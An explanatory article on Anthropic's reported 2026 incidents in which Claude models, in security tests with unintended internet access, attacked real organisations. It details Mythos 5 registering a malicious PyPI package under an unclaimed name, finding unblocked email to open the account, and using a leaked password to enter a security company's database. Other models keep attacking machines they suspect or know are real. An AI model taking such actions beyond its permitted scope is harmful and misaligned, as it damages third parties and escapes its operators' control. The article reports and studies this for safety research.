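In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. In each test, the model had to find secret information on a fictional company's machines. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. Anthropic first said the models attacked the real systems because they mistook them for part of the exercise. In September it published a fuller assessment that added a fourth incident and withdrew part of this explanation. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

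The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. The model read that an employee of the fictional company regularly installed a software package whose name nobody had registered on PyPI, the public library of Python packages. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name, but it needed an email address to open an account. It tried many email providers. Some required a phone number, so it looked for a way to get one and searched for cryptocurrency to pay for it. It eventually found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used a password that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.

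Throughout, the model described its surroundings as a simulation. When real security scanners installed its package, it treated the scanners as part of the exercise. Anthropic later showed each result the model had received to a fresh copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether it came from a real or simulated system. The copies judged 79 percent of the results real. In the original run, the model had clearly called the evidence real in only 1 percent of its steps.

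This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. The copies were asked a direct question, whereas the original model was working on its task and any comment it made on the subject was unprompted. The copies also hadn't read the instructions, which included a false statement that there was no internet access. This was reasonable to believe at the start.

A second experiment avoids the first of these problems. Anthropic stopped the transcript at many points and asked the model directly whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model decided to publish the package, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88 percent of its answers. By the time it published it, more than a thousand actions later, the figure was close to zero, although the evidence that the systems were real had grown.

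The model could therefore recognise the evidence but made less and less use of it. Its actions did not depend much on what it said about its surroundings, so a false belief does not explain them well. When researchers added signs that the internet was real just before the decision to publish, the share of replies that mentioned this possibility rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which the model went ahead stayed at about 45 percent. Only a flat statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 percent of the replays.

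The model was also more likely to stop if it had been corrected recently. Researchers inserted a reminder to leave all other systems alone. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40 percent of the time when three of its own turns came in between. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". It resembles a repetition loop, in which each repetition makes another more likely, except that the model repeated a course of action while changing the details.

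In another incident, an unreleased research model lost its target when the test machine shut down. It spent a long time checking whether the internet it had reached was real and wrongly concluded that it was in a replica. It then attacked neighbouring machines on the network until it recognised the name of a real company and stopped. The model may have broken out of its routine by luck. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of runs. If that chance stayed the same for every ten actions, the model would need more than 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping. As with Brockmann's wasps, nobody knows whether the chance stays constant.

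When Anthropic changed the instructions so that the same model could end the task without penalty if the test had broken down, the model gave up every time within four turns of losing its target. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the harness kept the task running. So part of what looked like blind persistence occurred because the models could neither complete the task nor leave it.

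Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the company it was attacking was real, but it held on to another assumption, that it had permission because the company's name matched the fictional target's. As one would expect, further evidence that the company was real made no difference. The rate at which the model continued fell from 69 to 23 percent when a notice on the company's system forbade access, and to zero when a direct message forbade it. Its behaviour was much less rigid than it first appeared, as long as the new information addressed the assumption that it had permission.

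A general lack of ability does not explain these failures well. In the same year, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and helped solve long-standing open problems. Mythos 5 itself had been quite ingenious in getting its package published.

Anthropic has since tested newer models in an imitation of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31 percent, and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. The newer models acted harmfully only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. This time that was true, which makes the result hard to interpret. Researchers who want to find out whether a model will notice that its surroundings are real need a test that would convince even a careful model but harm nobody if the model is careless.
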